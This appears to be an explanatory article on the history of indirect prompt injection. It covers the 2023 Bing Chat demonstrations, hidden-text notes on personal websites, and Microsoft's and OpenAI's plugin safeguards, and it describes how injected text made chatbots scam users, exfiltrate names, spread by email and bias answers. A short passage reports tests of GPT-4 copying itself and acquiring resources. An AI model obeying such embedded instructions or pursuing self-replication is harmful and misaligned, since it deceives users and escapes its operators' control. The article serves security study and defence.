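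Greshake and colleagues use the term more loosely. They describe a user who published a critical post about Bing Chat and then asked the chatbot to look them up. Bing Chat read the post and became hostile, which the researchers regard as an accidental indirect injection. But the post contained criticism, not instructions, so the incident showed a broader problem than injected instructions, namely that retrieved text can change a chatbot's behavior.

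Suppose a user asks an assistant to order the ingredients on a recipe page. The request gives the page's author some authority, and an assistant that refused to follow the recipe would be useless. But that authority covers only the task. If the page also contains an instruction to send the user's address book to its author, that instruction is an injection, even though the user chose the page and trusts it. The case is less clear if the recipe names a brand of butter because a dairy paid for the mention. The user asked for the recipe as written, so this looks more like an undisclosed advertisement than an injection.

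Mark Riedl added white text on a white background to his academic profile page, asking Bing to mention his expertise in time travel. Bing then did so when it answered questions about him, according to Willison, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023). This is an indirect prompt injection because the model followed text that Riedl had written for it, and people who wanted a biography got his joke. The harm was trivial, but a company could use the same method to have an assistant recommend its products.

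Many website owners put instructions for chatbots on their own pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They probably missed some, because they searched for known phrases. The sites' own operators had written 81% of the injections. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which included material from two other sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation. The most common template asked for random numbers.

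A site owner who doesn't want AI companies to copy the site may be justified in writing such text. The text still meets the definition if a model follows it, because the definition concerns who controls the assistant, not whether they were right to take control.

Published definitions differ on whether a hostile instruction that the model ignores counts as indirect prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as inducing a model to follow embedded instructions, but they counted all text that functioned as an instruction to a model, whether or not any model followed it. Chang and colleagues classify an attack by its author's intent. The simplest solution is to call ignored text an attempted injection, and to call an injection successful only when a model follows it.

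An instruction can also be conditional. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an attacker adds to an invoice an instruction that applies only if the user asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant will appear to ignore the instruction while summarizing the invoice, but may follow it later in the same conversation, when the user decides to pay.

### Who discovered it

In a paper published in February 2023, Greshake and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly assumed an attacker would prompt the model directly. In a revised version that May, they called the indirect route "completely uninvestigated." Whether they discovered indirect prompt injection depends on whether discovery means foreseeing the problem, naming it or demonstrating it in a product.

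Engineers had understood the general problem for decades. When Schneier wrote about prompt injection on his blog in September 2022, a commenter, Clive Robinson, traced the problem to the late 1960s. He argued that such attacks will always be possible if nothing reliably marks where the instructions stop and the data starts. Another reader, AJ, compared prompt injection to macros in Microsoft Word, small programs inside a document that can run on the computer of whoever opens it. Macros resemble indirect prompt injection in particular, because a stranger can use a document to attack the person who opens it. David Leppik replied that Word users could at least turn macros off.

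Hackaday's *Prompt Injection* treats the new attacks as the logical conclusion of an old joke in which people set off each other's voice assistants. The joke was fairly harmless unless the device could do something like order from Amazon.

OpenAI had considered the risks of connecting a language model to the web in its WebGPT paper of December 2021. Nakano and colleagues worried that a model might alter the web, for instance by editing Wikipedia to create a reference it could then cite. Their discussion of live web access does not mention the risk that text on the web might change what the model does.

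In 2022, other researchers came closer to describing indirect prompt injection. Preamble's report to OpenAI in May described "command injection" in text that GPT-3 was supposed to classify. Preamble's explanation of the attack refers to a user issuing commands, although such text could also be written by a stranger. Perez and Ribeiro also had malicious users in mind.

The clearest precursor is an example Selvi published in December 2022. A website uses a model to check posts for hate speech, and someone adds a line to an abusive post so that the model reports nothing wrong. Selvi showed the model doing so. The person who writes the post is not the one relying on the model, so the example meets all three conditions above. However, it was one of several examples in an introduction to prompt injection, and Selvi did not treat it as a separate kind of attack or extend it to assistants that search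 the web.

"Completely uninvestigated" is therefore slightly too strong if it covers any third-party text, but it is fair for retrieval, because none of these earlier writers had worked out what could happen when an assistant fetches a page an attacker has prepared for it. Greshake and colleagues studied this systematically, covering how the attacker's text might reach an assistant, whom it might target and what the attacker could gain.

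They also supplied the name "indirect prompt injection," which the British government article and both of the 2026 studies use. On 13 March, Rickard (2023) was still calling the same idea "endpoint poisoning" in *On Prompt Injection*.

In the February paper, the researchers relied mainly on applications they had built themselves. They acknowledged that they lacked access to a wide range of real products and could not verify whether current systems were vulnerable. Almost immediately afterwards, they demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's public chatbot, using a website that the victim had open in the browser. Willison drew attention to the attack on 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

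## The first demonstrations on Bing Chat and test applications

Greshake and colleagues wrote the February 2023 version of their paper before they had used Bing Chat. Co-author Sahar Abdelnabi explained in CyberWire's April 2023 podcast episode *A dark side to LLMs* that the chatbot was not yet available to them in Germany. They did all the experiments and writing in one week. The May 2023 revision adds a long series of tests on Bing Chat, so it is much better evidence about a product the public was using.

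### Mock applications in February

For the February tests, the researchers used LangChain, an open-source library, to connect a language model to simulated tools. The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that many developers used at the time. Depending on the test, it could search, open a page, read and send email, or save notes.

In one test, a user asked when Albert Einstein was born. The search returned Einstein's Wikipedia article, to which the researchers had added a short instruction that visitors would not normally see. This instruction made the model look up a second set of instructions, and the model then gave the correct date in a pirate accent. The accent was a harmless but noticeable sign that the model had followed the injected instructions. Such two-stage attacks could work even when the injection made up as little as 1.8% of the context window, so a long article does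 not necessarily prevent them.

Other tests gave the attacker more lasting control. In one, a mock assistant saved an injected instruction in its notes, and the researchers then reset the assistant. It behaved normally until the user asked about their last conversation, when it read the note and began following the instruction again. In another test, the model checked a web address for new instructions, which would let an attacker change them later. The researchers found it difficult to make the model keep checking over several exchanges.

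A mock email assistant received a party invitation containing an instruction to send the same message to everyone in the user's address book, and it sent the message to all three made-up contacts. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and Greshake and colleagues argued that a message like this could spread between assistants in the same way. The published log ends after the first assistant sends its copies, so it doesn't show the message spreading through other assistants.

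The researchers also ran small tests on two real products. ChatGPT could not browse the web yet, so they pasted in an article with an instruction in the middle, and ChatGPT started talking like a pirate. They also changed the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, by putting an injection in a comment in a different file. The effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and became much weaker in larger programs. Programmers who import a stranger's code already let it run on their computers, so an injection adds less danger here than it might elsewhere. The researchers were concerned that only a person reading the code could detect the injection.

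In February, the researchers wrote that models often lost track of the attacker's goal and that an injection might work only in rare cases. They expected larger models to follow injected instructions better. By April, Abdelnabi reported that most of the attacks worked on Bing Chat, which ran on the newer GPT-4, and that they worked much better than on the older model. Perez and Ribeiro had also found that their attacks worked best on the most capable GPT-3 model they tested. But Abdelnabi's team had several more weeks of practice by April, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement.

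### Bing Chat in the Edge sidebar

Microsoft announced its AI-powered search engine and a new version of its Edge browser on 7 February 2023, according to a timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). Edge could show Bing Chat in a sidebar next to a web page. If users allowed the chatbot to read the page, they could ask for a summary without copying the text.

This let the researchers show Bing Chat a page without waiting for a search engine to find it. For their first public demonstration, they made a website with an injection in text of font size zero. A web page by Greshake shows a user opening the site and chatting with Bing in the sidebar. The chatbot introduced itself as a stand-in for the regular Bing, adopted a pirate accent and tried to find out the user's name, which it was supposed to pass to the attacker through a link. The user did not have to ask about the website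 for this to happen.

Other versions were designed to get money from users. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* describes one in which Bing Chat offered to place an order for the user and asked for a credit card number. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes another in which the chatbot posed as a Microsoft employee selling the company's products at a discount. Greshake told Vice that an injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page.

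Hackaday (2023) called the attack "maybe not very threatening" because the user must already be on a compromised website. Greshake pointed out that the attacker does not need to control the whole site and could put the injection in a comment. This makes the danger much wider, since many reputable sites publish comments and reviews from strangers. However, the method could only reach people using the sidebar with page access turned on, not everyone who searched with Bing.

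In the May paper's tests, the researchers opened files stored on their own computers so that nobody else could come across the injections. The tests show how Bing Chat responded to hostile text it had read, but not how easily an attacker could get a search to retrieve that text. Abdelnabi thought attackers might do this with the tricks websites already use to raise their search rankings.

### The harms shown in May

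The revised paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, covers many more harms than the first version. It adds mock applications built on GPT-4, but most of the new tests used Bing Chat.

| Harm | What the assistant did | Where the researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Coaxing out personal details | Asked for the user's name and offered a link that would carry it to the attacker | Bing Chat |
| Scam links | Promised an Amazon gift card to users who logged in, or added the attacker's link to real search results | Bing Chat |
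| False summaries | Gave answers that contradicted the sources it cited | Bing Chat |
| One-sided answers | Took the political side that the injection attributed to the user | Bing Chat |
| Hiding a source | Left the *New York Times* out of a news summary and disparaged it | Bing Chat |
| Hidden advertising | Favored one brand of camera | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | Stalled, stopped searching or gave unhelpful answers | Bing Chat |
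| Self-copying email | Sent the attacker's message to every contact | Mock application |
| Persistence in memory | Followed a saved injection after a reset | Mock application |
| Remote control | Fetched new orders from the attacker | Mock application |
| Altered code suggestions | Changed its suggestions after reading another file | GitHub Copilot |

An attacker did not have to predict what the user would ask. In the test of one-sided answers, the injection described an imaginary user, either a liberal from San Francisco or a conservative from Texas, and told Bing Chat to agree with that person's views. The injection did not mention Donald Trump or the pandemic. When asked how Trump had handled COVID-19, Bing Chat harshly criticized him if the imaginary user was liberal and strongly praised him if the user was conservative. The favorable answer cited CNN, the *New York Times* and CNBC.

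Bing Chat also looked for evidence to support what the attacker wanted. When the attacker injected an instruction to hide the *New York Times*, Bing Chat left the newspaper out of a summary of the day's headlines, though it still appeared among the links. When the user asked about the newspaper directly, Bing Chat accused it of spreading misinformation. In one session, it argued that the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited an unrelated article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge.

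Another injection told Bing Chat to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat did so, and it misrepresented an article that it summarized correctly without an injection, so the error was unlikely to be an ordinary mistake. The researchers could not tell whether the injection alone caused it, because false statements earlier in the conversation may also have influenced the summary.

Some of the attacks on Bing Chat's service also produced misleading answers. In one, the chatbot replaced the letters in its search terms with identical-looking characters, so the searches failed without any visible sign. It sometimes made up an answer anyway and cited an irrelevant page. In a test on 4 April, the first source it cited was the date and calendar site timeanddate.com. The researchers attributed this to the year "2023," the only part of the query the chatbot had not altered.

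The mock applications provide weaker evidence for the email, memory and remote-control attacks. Their developer instructions told GPT-4 to avoid prompt injections, but it followed the injected text anyway, which suggests that such a warning offers little protection. However, the researchers passed the emails, web pages and saved notes to GPT-4 as system messages, which developers normally use for their own instructions. An application that kept retrieved text out of system messages might have resisted better. The email also falsely stated that the user had told the assistant to obey its sender, and the mock assistant could send messages without the user's approval. In the remote-control test, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already taken over the model.

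The researchers later slightly overstated their results. In *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) wrote that all the attacks had worked as predicted on systems such as Bing. Abdelnabi's "most" is closer to what the paper shows, because the paper reports the email and memory attacks only on mock applications.

### How often the attacks worked

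Greshake and colleagues did not report success rates for their attacks. They explained that a conversation can go in many directions, so a fair test would have to vary the user's questions, the injections and the topics, and run each combination several times. They left this to later work, and other researchers have since measured success rates.

They did observe that the injections were easy to write and often worked as intended on the first attempt. They left spelling and grammar mistakes in the published versions to show how little polish an attack needed. This is useful evidence that writing an injection took little skill, although the people writing them had been studying the subject for weeks. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because "often" could mean six drafts out of ten or nine, and an injection that works once may fail the next time.

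An attacker may not need a high success rate, however. If 10,000 people open a page while using a vulnerable chatbot, an injection that works on one visit in twenty will take over about 500 conversations. The researchers had similarly argued in February that even a small chance of success can cause significant harm.

The researchers showed that Bing Chat would attempt fraud on an attacker's behalf, but they did not test whether users would believe the scams. They noticed that the chatbot sometimes asked for information too blatantly or gave answers that few people would accept.

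The Bing Chat tests were also hard for others to repeat exactly. The researchers published their prompts, but they could not control the model's settings, and its answers depended on a changing web. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) noted that the researchers had carried out most of their experiments by hand and built their own test systems. These limits cast little doubt on the central result, because a single success is enough to show that a web page could take over Bing Chat. But the study can't be used to estimate how large the risk was or to compare products.

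The researchers also had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, the products most like their mock assistants, so they could test some of the most serious attacks only in simulation.

### Hidden notes on personal websites

Two professors tried harmless injections on the public web, which Greshake and colleagues had avoided. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told MIT Technology Review for a 3 April 2023 article that he had added a line of white text to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. When he later tried GPT-4, it wrote that he had won several awards "but unfortunately none for his work with cows."

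Narayanan described this as a successful injection against Bing, but the sentence he quoted came from GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, and the article does not explain how GPT-4 accessed his page. The example is therefore good evidence that a hidden note could influence the model, but less clear evidence about Microsoft's product. Narayanan concluded more broadly that "essentially any text on the web" could make chatbots misbehave if someone worded it the right way. His one example, a joke about cows, doesn't establish this, but the tests on Bing Chat made it plausible.

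Mark Riedl's hidden note about time travel, which Willison reported on 14 April, affected Bing itself. Bing found the text through a search, and the user did not need to have the page open. The researchers had used local files, so this example adds some of the evidence their tests lacked.

Riedl had an advantage over most attackers, because his own profile page is an obvious result for a search on his name. A scammer who wanted to reach people looking for a camera would have to compete with many other pages. A 2024 article quoted on grishka.me reported that Bing no longer called Riedl a time travel expert, but the quoted passage doesn't explain why. Microsoft may have blocked the trick, or Bing may have stopped using that part of the page.

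The entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina built a website, Bring Sydney Back, around an injection. Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* reported that hidden text on the site could make the Bing sidebar return to its earlier persona, Sydney. This was another injection on the public web, but as in the first demonstration, the visitor had to open the site.

People soon found more practical uses for hidden notes. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who had written about a strange conversation with Bing Chat, later found that chatbots described him unfavorably. infoDOCKET (2024) reported that he added invisible text to his website telling AI models to portray him well.

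### Microsoft's answers

Microsoft was answering questions about prompt injection within a week of announcing Bing Chat. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had used a direct injection to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, including its codename, Sydney. On 14 February, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the instructions were genuine, according to an update to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The company also said that its controls were continuously evolving, according to a Wikipedia article reproduced by PrivacyTools, but this statement is too vague to count as a safety claim.

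Microsoft was more specific about the indirect attack, telling Vice that it was acting to protect customers and that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge." It promised to improve the product's security before general release and advised people to be careful about giving out sensitive information.

The statement about Edge may well have been accurate for the demonstration Vice described, which relied on the sidebar reading an open page. It would be wrong about indirect prompt injection in general, since Bing picked up Riedl's note through a search. The advice to be careful is sensible, but it is hardest to follow when a scam appears to come from Microsoft's own chatbot.

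Microsoft also stopped Bing Chat from reading sites hosted on GitHub Pages, according to Greshake, whose own demonstration page was hosted there. Blocking a host stops all attacks from it, including undiscovered ones, but it also blocks every harmless site there, and the same malicious text can still work from another host.

Microsoft did not publish how Bing Chat's filters worked. Greshake and colleagues inferred that they checked the user's messages and the chatbot's answers, but not the web pages it read. A filter on the user's messages can catch some jailbreaks but not an indirect injection, because the user's message is innocent. A filter on the answers can block openly abusive text, but a friendly question about someone's name or a recommendation for a camera looks much the same whether or not an attacker prompted it.

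Checking web pages as well would have covered the missing part, but Greshake and colleagues argued that a model capable enough to understand a disguised instruction might also obey it, while a simpler model might not recognize it. When they disguised one injection as a string of meaningless-looking characters, Bing Chat decoded and followed it. They also considered a supervising model that never reads the retrieved pages and looks only for signs of an attack in the conversation. This might catch some scams, but it would probably miss false summaries, because recognizing those requires comparing the answer with the source.

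In April 2023, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's work on AI security, told MIT Technology Review, "There is no silver bullet at this point." He did not comment on whether his team had found evidence of indirect prompt injection before the launch. Microsoft said it was monitoring how people might misuse its products and working to reduce the risks. Narayanan criticized AI companies for dealing with attacks one at a time and thought they should do much more research in advance.

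Microsoft fixed some of the ways an injection could cause harm. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a researcher reported on 8 April that Bing Chat could leak data through images, and Microsoft then restricted where Bing Chat could load images from. The researcher learned of the fix on 15 June. Such restrictions can help even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions.

Greshake's team told Microsoft, OpenAI and Germany's federal office for information security about the attacks once the attacks worked on Bing. The May paper said only that a foolproof solution was hard to imagine, but by the time of the Black Hat talk, the team had concluded that "there can be no mitigation." That conclusion goes too far if it means that nothing can reduce the risk, since limiting what an assistant can do clearly helps. But the view that no defense will be complete still has support. Slashdot's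 *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes a July 2026 report on a paper arguing that the way language models identify who is instructing them makes full security impossible.

In March 2024, Microsoft announced Prompt Shields, a set of filters for developers who build their own assistants on Azure. Fortune (2024) reported that the filters were meant to detect and block suspicious inputs in real time, including indirect injections. It mistakenly described these injections as malicious instructions in a model's training data. That is data poisoning, and a real-time filter can only check what an assistant reads during use.

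## The safeguards OpenAI announced for plugins and browsing

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's plugins and web browser on 23 March 2023, about three weeks after Greshake's team first showed a web page taking over Bing Chat. OpenAI listed several safeguards, some quite specific, and disclosed that its own testers had found ways for plugins to carry out prompt injection. Whether the safeguards dealt with that problem depends on how ChatGPT and a plugin exchanged text.

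### How ChatGPT used a plugin

To connect a service to ChatGPT, a developer had to write two files, a manifest and an API specification. The manifest gave basic facts, such as the plugin's name and how users logged in, and described what the plugin did, once for people and once for the model. The API specification listed the requests that the service would accept from another program and explained each one in plain English.

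*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) printed simplified versions of both files for the travel company Kayak. According to the description for the model, the plugin could search for flights, places to stay and rental cars, or suggest where to go on a budget. The specification described a flight search and the details it needed, with a note that the plugin would estimate the starting point if the request left it out.

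Suppose a user has enabled this plugin and asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon in May. Kayak's description and its list of requests are already in the context window. The model selects the plugin based on its description, picks the flight search request, and fills in the destination and dates. OpenAI's software sends the request to Kayak's server and pastes the response into the context window, and the model uses it to write an answer. The request may also include details the user didn't type, such as their country and state.

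According to documentation quoted in *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the model chose when to call a plugin and could do so if that seemed relevant to the user's question. Users could enable up to three plugins at a time, according to a guide from MIT Sloan, and ChatGPT might use none of them. OpenAI also trained the model to use plugins. In *GPT-4 Plugs In*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the software company Wolfram, one of the first partners, as saying that ChatGPT had learned when to use the company's plugin.

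The documentation also said users would not see the description that ChatGPT received. Kayak's descriptions for users and for ChatGPT were identical except for a period at the end, but the format did not require them to match.

Outsiders could therefore get text into the context window through either the plugin's description, which its developer wrote, or its results. The results came from the developer's server but could include text by people unconnected to the developer, such as hotel guests' reviews.

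### What OpenAI announced

The table lists the measures in OpenAI's announcement. Where OpenAI did not name the harm a measure was meant to address, the last column gives the most likely one.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI described | Harm it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited early access | A waiting list, with places at first for a small number of developers and ChatGPT Plus subscribers | Unforeseen problems that affect many people at once |
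| Red-teaming | Tests by its own staff and by outsiders | Fraud, spam, prompt injection, evasion of safety rules and misuse of information sent to plugins |
| Limits on "risky plugin behaviors" | Measures based on the red-teamers' findings, none of them named | The same harms |
| User control | A choice of which plugins to enable, and actions in response to a user's "explicit request" | Actions that the user did not want |
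| Retrieval-only browser | A text browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms | Unwanted transactions on websites |
| Bing's filtering | Microsoft's work on reliable sources, and its "safe-mode" | False or offensive material |
| Visible sources | A display of the sites visited, and citations in the answer | Errors that users could not check |
| Isolated browsing service | A browser separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems | Damage to those systems |
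| Good conduct towards websites | A name that identified the browser, a limit on its rate of requests, and obedience to robots.txt, the file in which site owners list pages that programs should not fetch | Unwanted or excessive traffic |
| Code sandbox | A firewalled environment with no internet access and a limit on resources | Effects of the model's code on the outside world |

The claims about the browser and the sandbox are the easiest to test because each is about something the system could not do. OpenAI also acknowledged that the browser's restriction would reduce some risks but not eliminate them, and that cutting off the internet made the sandbox less useful.

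OpenAI's developer documentation added more rules, which Iqbal and colleagues collected. Plugins had to encrypt their communication with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would contact only the plugin's own web domain. OpenAI gave plugins user identifiers that lasted no more than a day, which made it harder to track someone across conversations. It also required user confirmation for some actions and reviewed plugins, though Iqbal and colleagues called the review process "frail."

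Most of these measures restricted one component at a time. Mowshowitz accepted that the sandbox's restrictions were real, "so long as you don't use a different plug-in" to get around them. OpenAI's browser could not fill in forms or carry out transactions, for instance, but OpenAI invited other companies to offer transactions through plugins. Instacart's plugin could order groceries. The plugin from Zapier, a company that links online services, connected ChatGPT to Gmail and Google Sheets, as TechCrunch reported on launch day.

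OpenAI's reasoning about its retrieval plugin has the same weakness. The plugin was free code that let an organization connect ChatGPT to its own files, notes and emails. The announcement argued that the plugin only added search results to the conversation, so it "doesn't have any external effects" and the main risk was to privacy. That is true of the plugin by itself, but an email in the search results may come from a stranger, and its text could affect what the model then asks another plugin to do.

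### Which safeguard addressed prompt injection

The announcement mentions prompt injection once, in the red-teamers' finding that plugins without safeguards could "perform sophisticated prompt injection." OpenAI did not explain what was sophisticated about the attacks, how often they worked, or whether they still worked with the safeguards in place.

OpenAI linked only three responses to the red-teamers' findings: the unspecified limits on plugin behavior, a clearer display of when and how plugins were operating, and a gradual release. Only the limits might have stopped an injection, and OpenAI described them as work in progress. A clearer display might help a user notice that ChatGPT had called a plugin for no good reason, but probably only after the call. Gradual release reduces the number of people exposed but does not protect those who have access.

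Saying that plugins "perform" the injection also suggests that the attacker is the plugin's developer, who could hide instructions in the plugin's description or results. OpenAI could reduce that danger by choosing its partners, and the first twelve were mostly well-known companies with reputations to protect. Choosing partners does much less to prevent attacks in which an honest developer's plugin passes on text written by a stranger.

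The announcement introduced a web browser but did not discuss instructions on web pages either. People were already discussing this risk in public, including in the work on Bing Chat. On 7 March, a reader called Matthias U had described it in a comment on Schneier's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). He imagined ChatGPT looking up an unfamiliar term on Wikipedia, finding an instruction hidden in the page's code and answering in pig Latin from then on. OpenAI's staff may well have considered such attacks, but the announcement did not name a defense against them.

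Some of the browser's safeguards might have helped indirectly against prompt injection. Bing's filtering could remove some malicious sites, but Microsoft had designed it to find unreliable or offensive pages, and a page containing an injection may not look like either. TechCrunch also pointed out that people can manipulate search rankings. Isolating the browser protected OpenAI's servers, but the text of each page still had to enter the model's context window for browsing to work.

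The browser restriction and the sandbox limited what a successful injection could do, which was sensible when nobody knew how to stop models from following injected instructions. But they could not protect users from a misleading answer, and they became less effective with every plugin that could send messages or spend money.

OpenAI's announcement says that plugins can act at a user's "explicit request", but not that the system blocks every other action. Enforcing that limit would have been a strong defense, because a web page's author is not the user. But the program that carries out tool calls receives what the model has written, and a call looks the same whether the user or a web page prompted it. The safeguard therefore depended largely on the model to determine whether the user had asked for an action, and an injection works by misleading the model about that.

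OpenAI's newer products rely much less on explicit requests. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working toward a goal between conversations, and let some plugins start a task when something changes in a connected app. Users set these up in advance and decide what a dot may do on its own, but they don't request each action.

### What OpenAI knew about tools from testing GPT-4

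OpenAI had released GPT-4, the model behind the new plugins, nine days earlier. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, has a short section on the model's use of other software. One red-teamer connected GPT-4 to tools that could search scientific papers and the web, look up molecules, suggest changes to them and check whether a supplier sold the result. Starting from a leukemia drug, the model found alternative chemicals for sale. OpenAI noted that someone could do the same with a dangerous compound.

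The red-teamer also tried to buy one of the chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red-teamer's home. OpenAI did not know whether this was a mistake or whether the supplier trusted the red-teamer's university connection.

The system card also describes tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help. The center put the model in a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating and gathering resources, but the center tested earlier versions, not the one OpenAI released.

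In the chemistry test, the danger came from the person instructing the model, and in the other test it came from the model's own behavior. Neither test involved a third party who planted instructions for the model to find. But OpenAI concluded more broadly that developers should test powerful systems "in context," together with the tools, people and organizations around them. This applies to plugins because a browser that is safe alone may not be safe when combined with an email plugin.

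### The argument for gradual release

OpenAI said it was releasing plugins gradually so that it could study their "real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges." The argument is that people will use a product in ways its makers did not expect, so a small release reveals problems that internal tests miss, and the company then fixes them before it lets more people in. If both steps work, a gradual release harms fewer people than a sudden one, and the company learns more than it would from further private testing.

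Some of OpenAI's own testers agreed that private testing was not enough. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen GPT-4 testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the *Financial Times*. One of them, Heather Frase of Georgetown University, said that "things behave differently once they're actually in use." She meant that testing had to continue after release, and she also wanted a public record of incidents, like those for cybersecurity. OpenAI's announcement did not promise such a record, which would let outsiders see which problems a company had found.

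A small release is better at revealing accidents than attacks. If a plugin books the wrong date, even a few hundred users will probably notice. But criminals have little reason to attack so few people and may wait until there are millions of users, so a trial without attacks is little evidence of what will happen later. Outside researchers can make up for this by attacking the product themselves, and OpenAI invited them to apply to its Researcher Access Program and submit safety evaluations. Yet Greshake's team, which knew more about indirect prompt injection than almost anyone, had no access to plugins when it revised its paper in May.

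The limits on access may also have been looser than they looked. Mowshowitz reported that people had found more than 80 unannounced plugins and could use them, because the only checks ran on the user's computer.

### Reactions in the spring of 2023

Many of the testers who spoke to Murgia thought OpenAI had assessed GPT-4 rigorously before its launch, but they worried about connecting such models to outside sources through plugins. Dan Hendrycks, a member of the red team, said that plugins risked creating a world in which humans were "out of the loop." He asked what would happen if a chatbot could publish private information, get into a bank account or send the police to someone's house, and he called for much more robust safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that it took safety seriously and had tested plugins before launch.

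Hendrycks also directed the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, so the more detailed objections in its *AI Safety Newsletter #1* aren't independent of his. The newsletter argued that a person previously had to carry out anything a chatbot suggested, whereas plugins let the model act by itself. This is broadly right, though OpenAI's user-confirmation rule kept a person involved in some actions.

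Mowshowitz also worried that less careful developers could use the same plugins with models that had weaker safety training. OpenAI had said it hoped for open standards, and he reported that people were already connecting plugins to Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. OpenAI's waiting list limited access to plugins only in ChatGPT.

The Center for AI Safety also objected to the direction of the industry. One proposal for controlling very capable AI systems was to confine them to writing text, and plugins set the opposite precedent. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier, which could act in more than 5,000 apps. In its newsletter, the Center wrote that OpenAI had probably put pressure on Anthropic to do this. The timing fits, but a week is little time to develop a product, so Anthropic may already have been working on it.

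Mowshowitz was scathing about the announcement. He thought the red-teamers had found "tons of problems, while checking for the wrong kind of problem." He also made the best argument that plugins added little danger, which was that developers could already connect GPT models to any software through OpenAI's paid API. He concluded that plugins still mattered because they made such connections easy for people who couldn't program, encouraged far more of them and could get everyone into bad habits. This seems right for prompt injection, since the number of potential victims depends on how many ordinary users connect their accounts.

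Others welcomed an early release because they expected it to go wrong. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that if companies were going to build these systems anyway, "I would rather they break now while stakes are low." Another replied that small failures might instead get the public used to privacy breaches and fraud, and so lead people to underestimate the larger risks. Both were guessing about how people would react, whereas OpenAI's argument depended on whether the company fixed problems before it expanded access, which is easier to check.

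### What happened as access widened

OpenAI began offering browsing and plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 12 May, 50 days after the announcement. The release note included instructions for turning the features on, but it didn't list any problems found during the trial or any fixes.

On 15 May, Willison linked to a successful injection through VoxScript, a plugin that could read the transcripts of YouTube videos. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had added instructions to the transcript of one of his own videos, and ChatGPT followed them when it summarized the video. The lawyer Ralph Losey doubted this and tried it himself. In *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4*, Losey (2023) reported that ChatGPT introduced itself as a genie and told a joke, as the transcript instructed, every time he asked for a summary on 18 May and early on 19 May.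 It ignored the instruction to print a message announcing that the injection had worked.

OpenAI had therefore not solved prompt injection before it widened access, although its red-teamers had found a form of it before the launch. The trial may still have been useful, since OpenAI could have fixed other faults or made injections harder without saying so. Losey thought someone had blocked Rehberger's attack soon after his tests, which would be learning from deployment. But in that case the fix came after the expansion, when many more people were using plugins.

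The number of plugins kept growing, and Iqbal and colleagues counted 268 in the store on 6 June. OpenAI made browsing more transparent on 24 May by letting users open the searches the model was running. It added browsing to the mobile app on 22 June.

OpenAI switched the browser off on 3 July because it could reproduce whole pages, and users had been reading paywalled articles with it. A help page quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) said the company wanted to "do right by content owners." According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content*, Microsoft's head of Bing had already said that Bing Chat had a mechanism to prevent this when publishers marked their pages as paywalled. He said he would tell OpenAI to check its own product.

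This shows a limit of the safeguards that OpenAI said it had inherited from Microsoft. OpenAI used Bing's search service, but the protection for paywalled articles was part of Bing Chat, so ChatGPT evidently did not get it automatically. OpenAI had never claimed that it would.

OpenAI found a problem in real use and withdrew browsing for almost three months, which is the best evidence that it would act on what it learned. But the problem came to light after every subscriber had access, and it mainly harmed publishers. OpenAI did not suspend third-party plugins after Rehberger's demonstration in May, and they stayed available while its own browser was off. The copying of whole articles may have been easier to fix than prompt injection, or OpenAI may have worried more about publishers' lawyers, but the reason is not clear from its notices.

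Browsing returned on 27 September. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had announced this only on social media. In the release note, OpenAI promised "current and authoritative information" with links to sources, but did not describe what it had changed or mention prompt injection. Twenty days later, browsing left beta, and subscribers no longer had to turn on an experimental setting to use it.

OpenAI closed plugins in March 2024 more because of their low popularity than because of their safety. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, noted in June 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly thought plugins had not yet found "product market fit," meaning that too few people wanted them in that form. The closure left the design largely intact. OpenAI said that GPTs, which replaced plugins, had "full feature parity" with them, according to Techopedia's *The End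 of ChatGPT Plugins*. Iqbal and colleagues observed that GPTs connected to outside services through "Actions," which had a similar structure.

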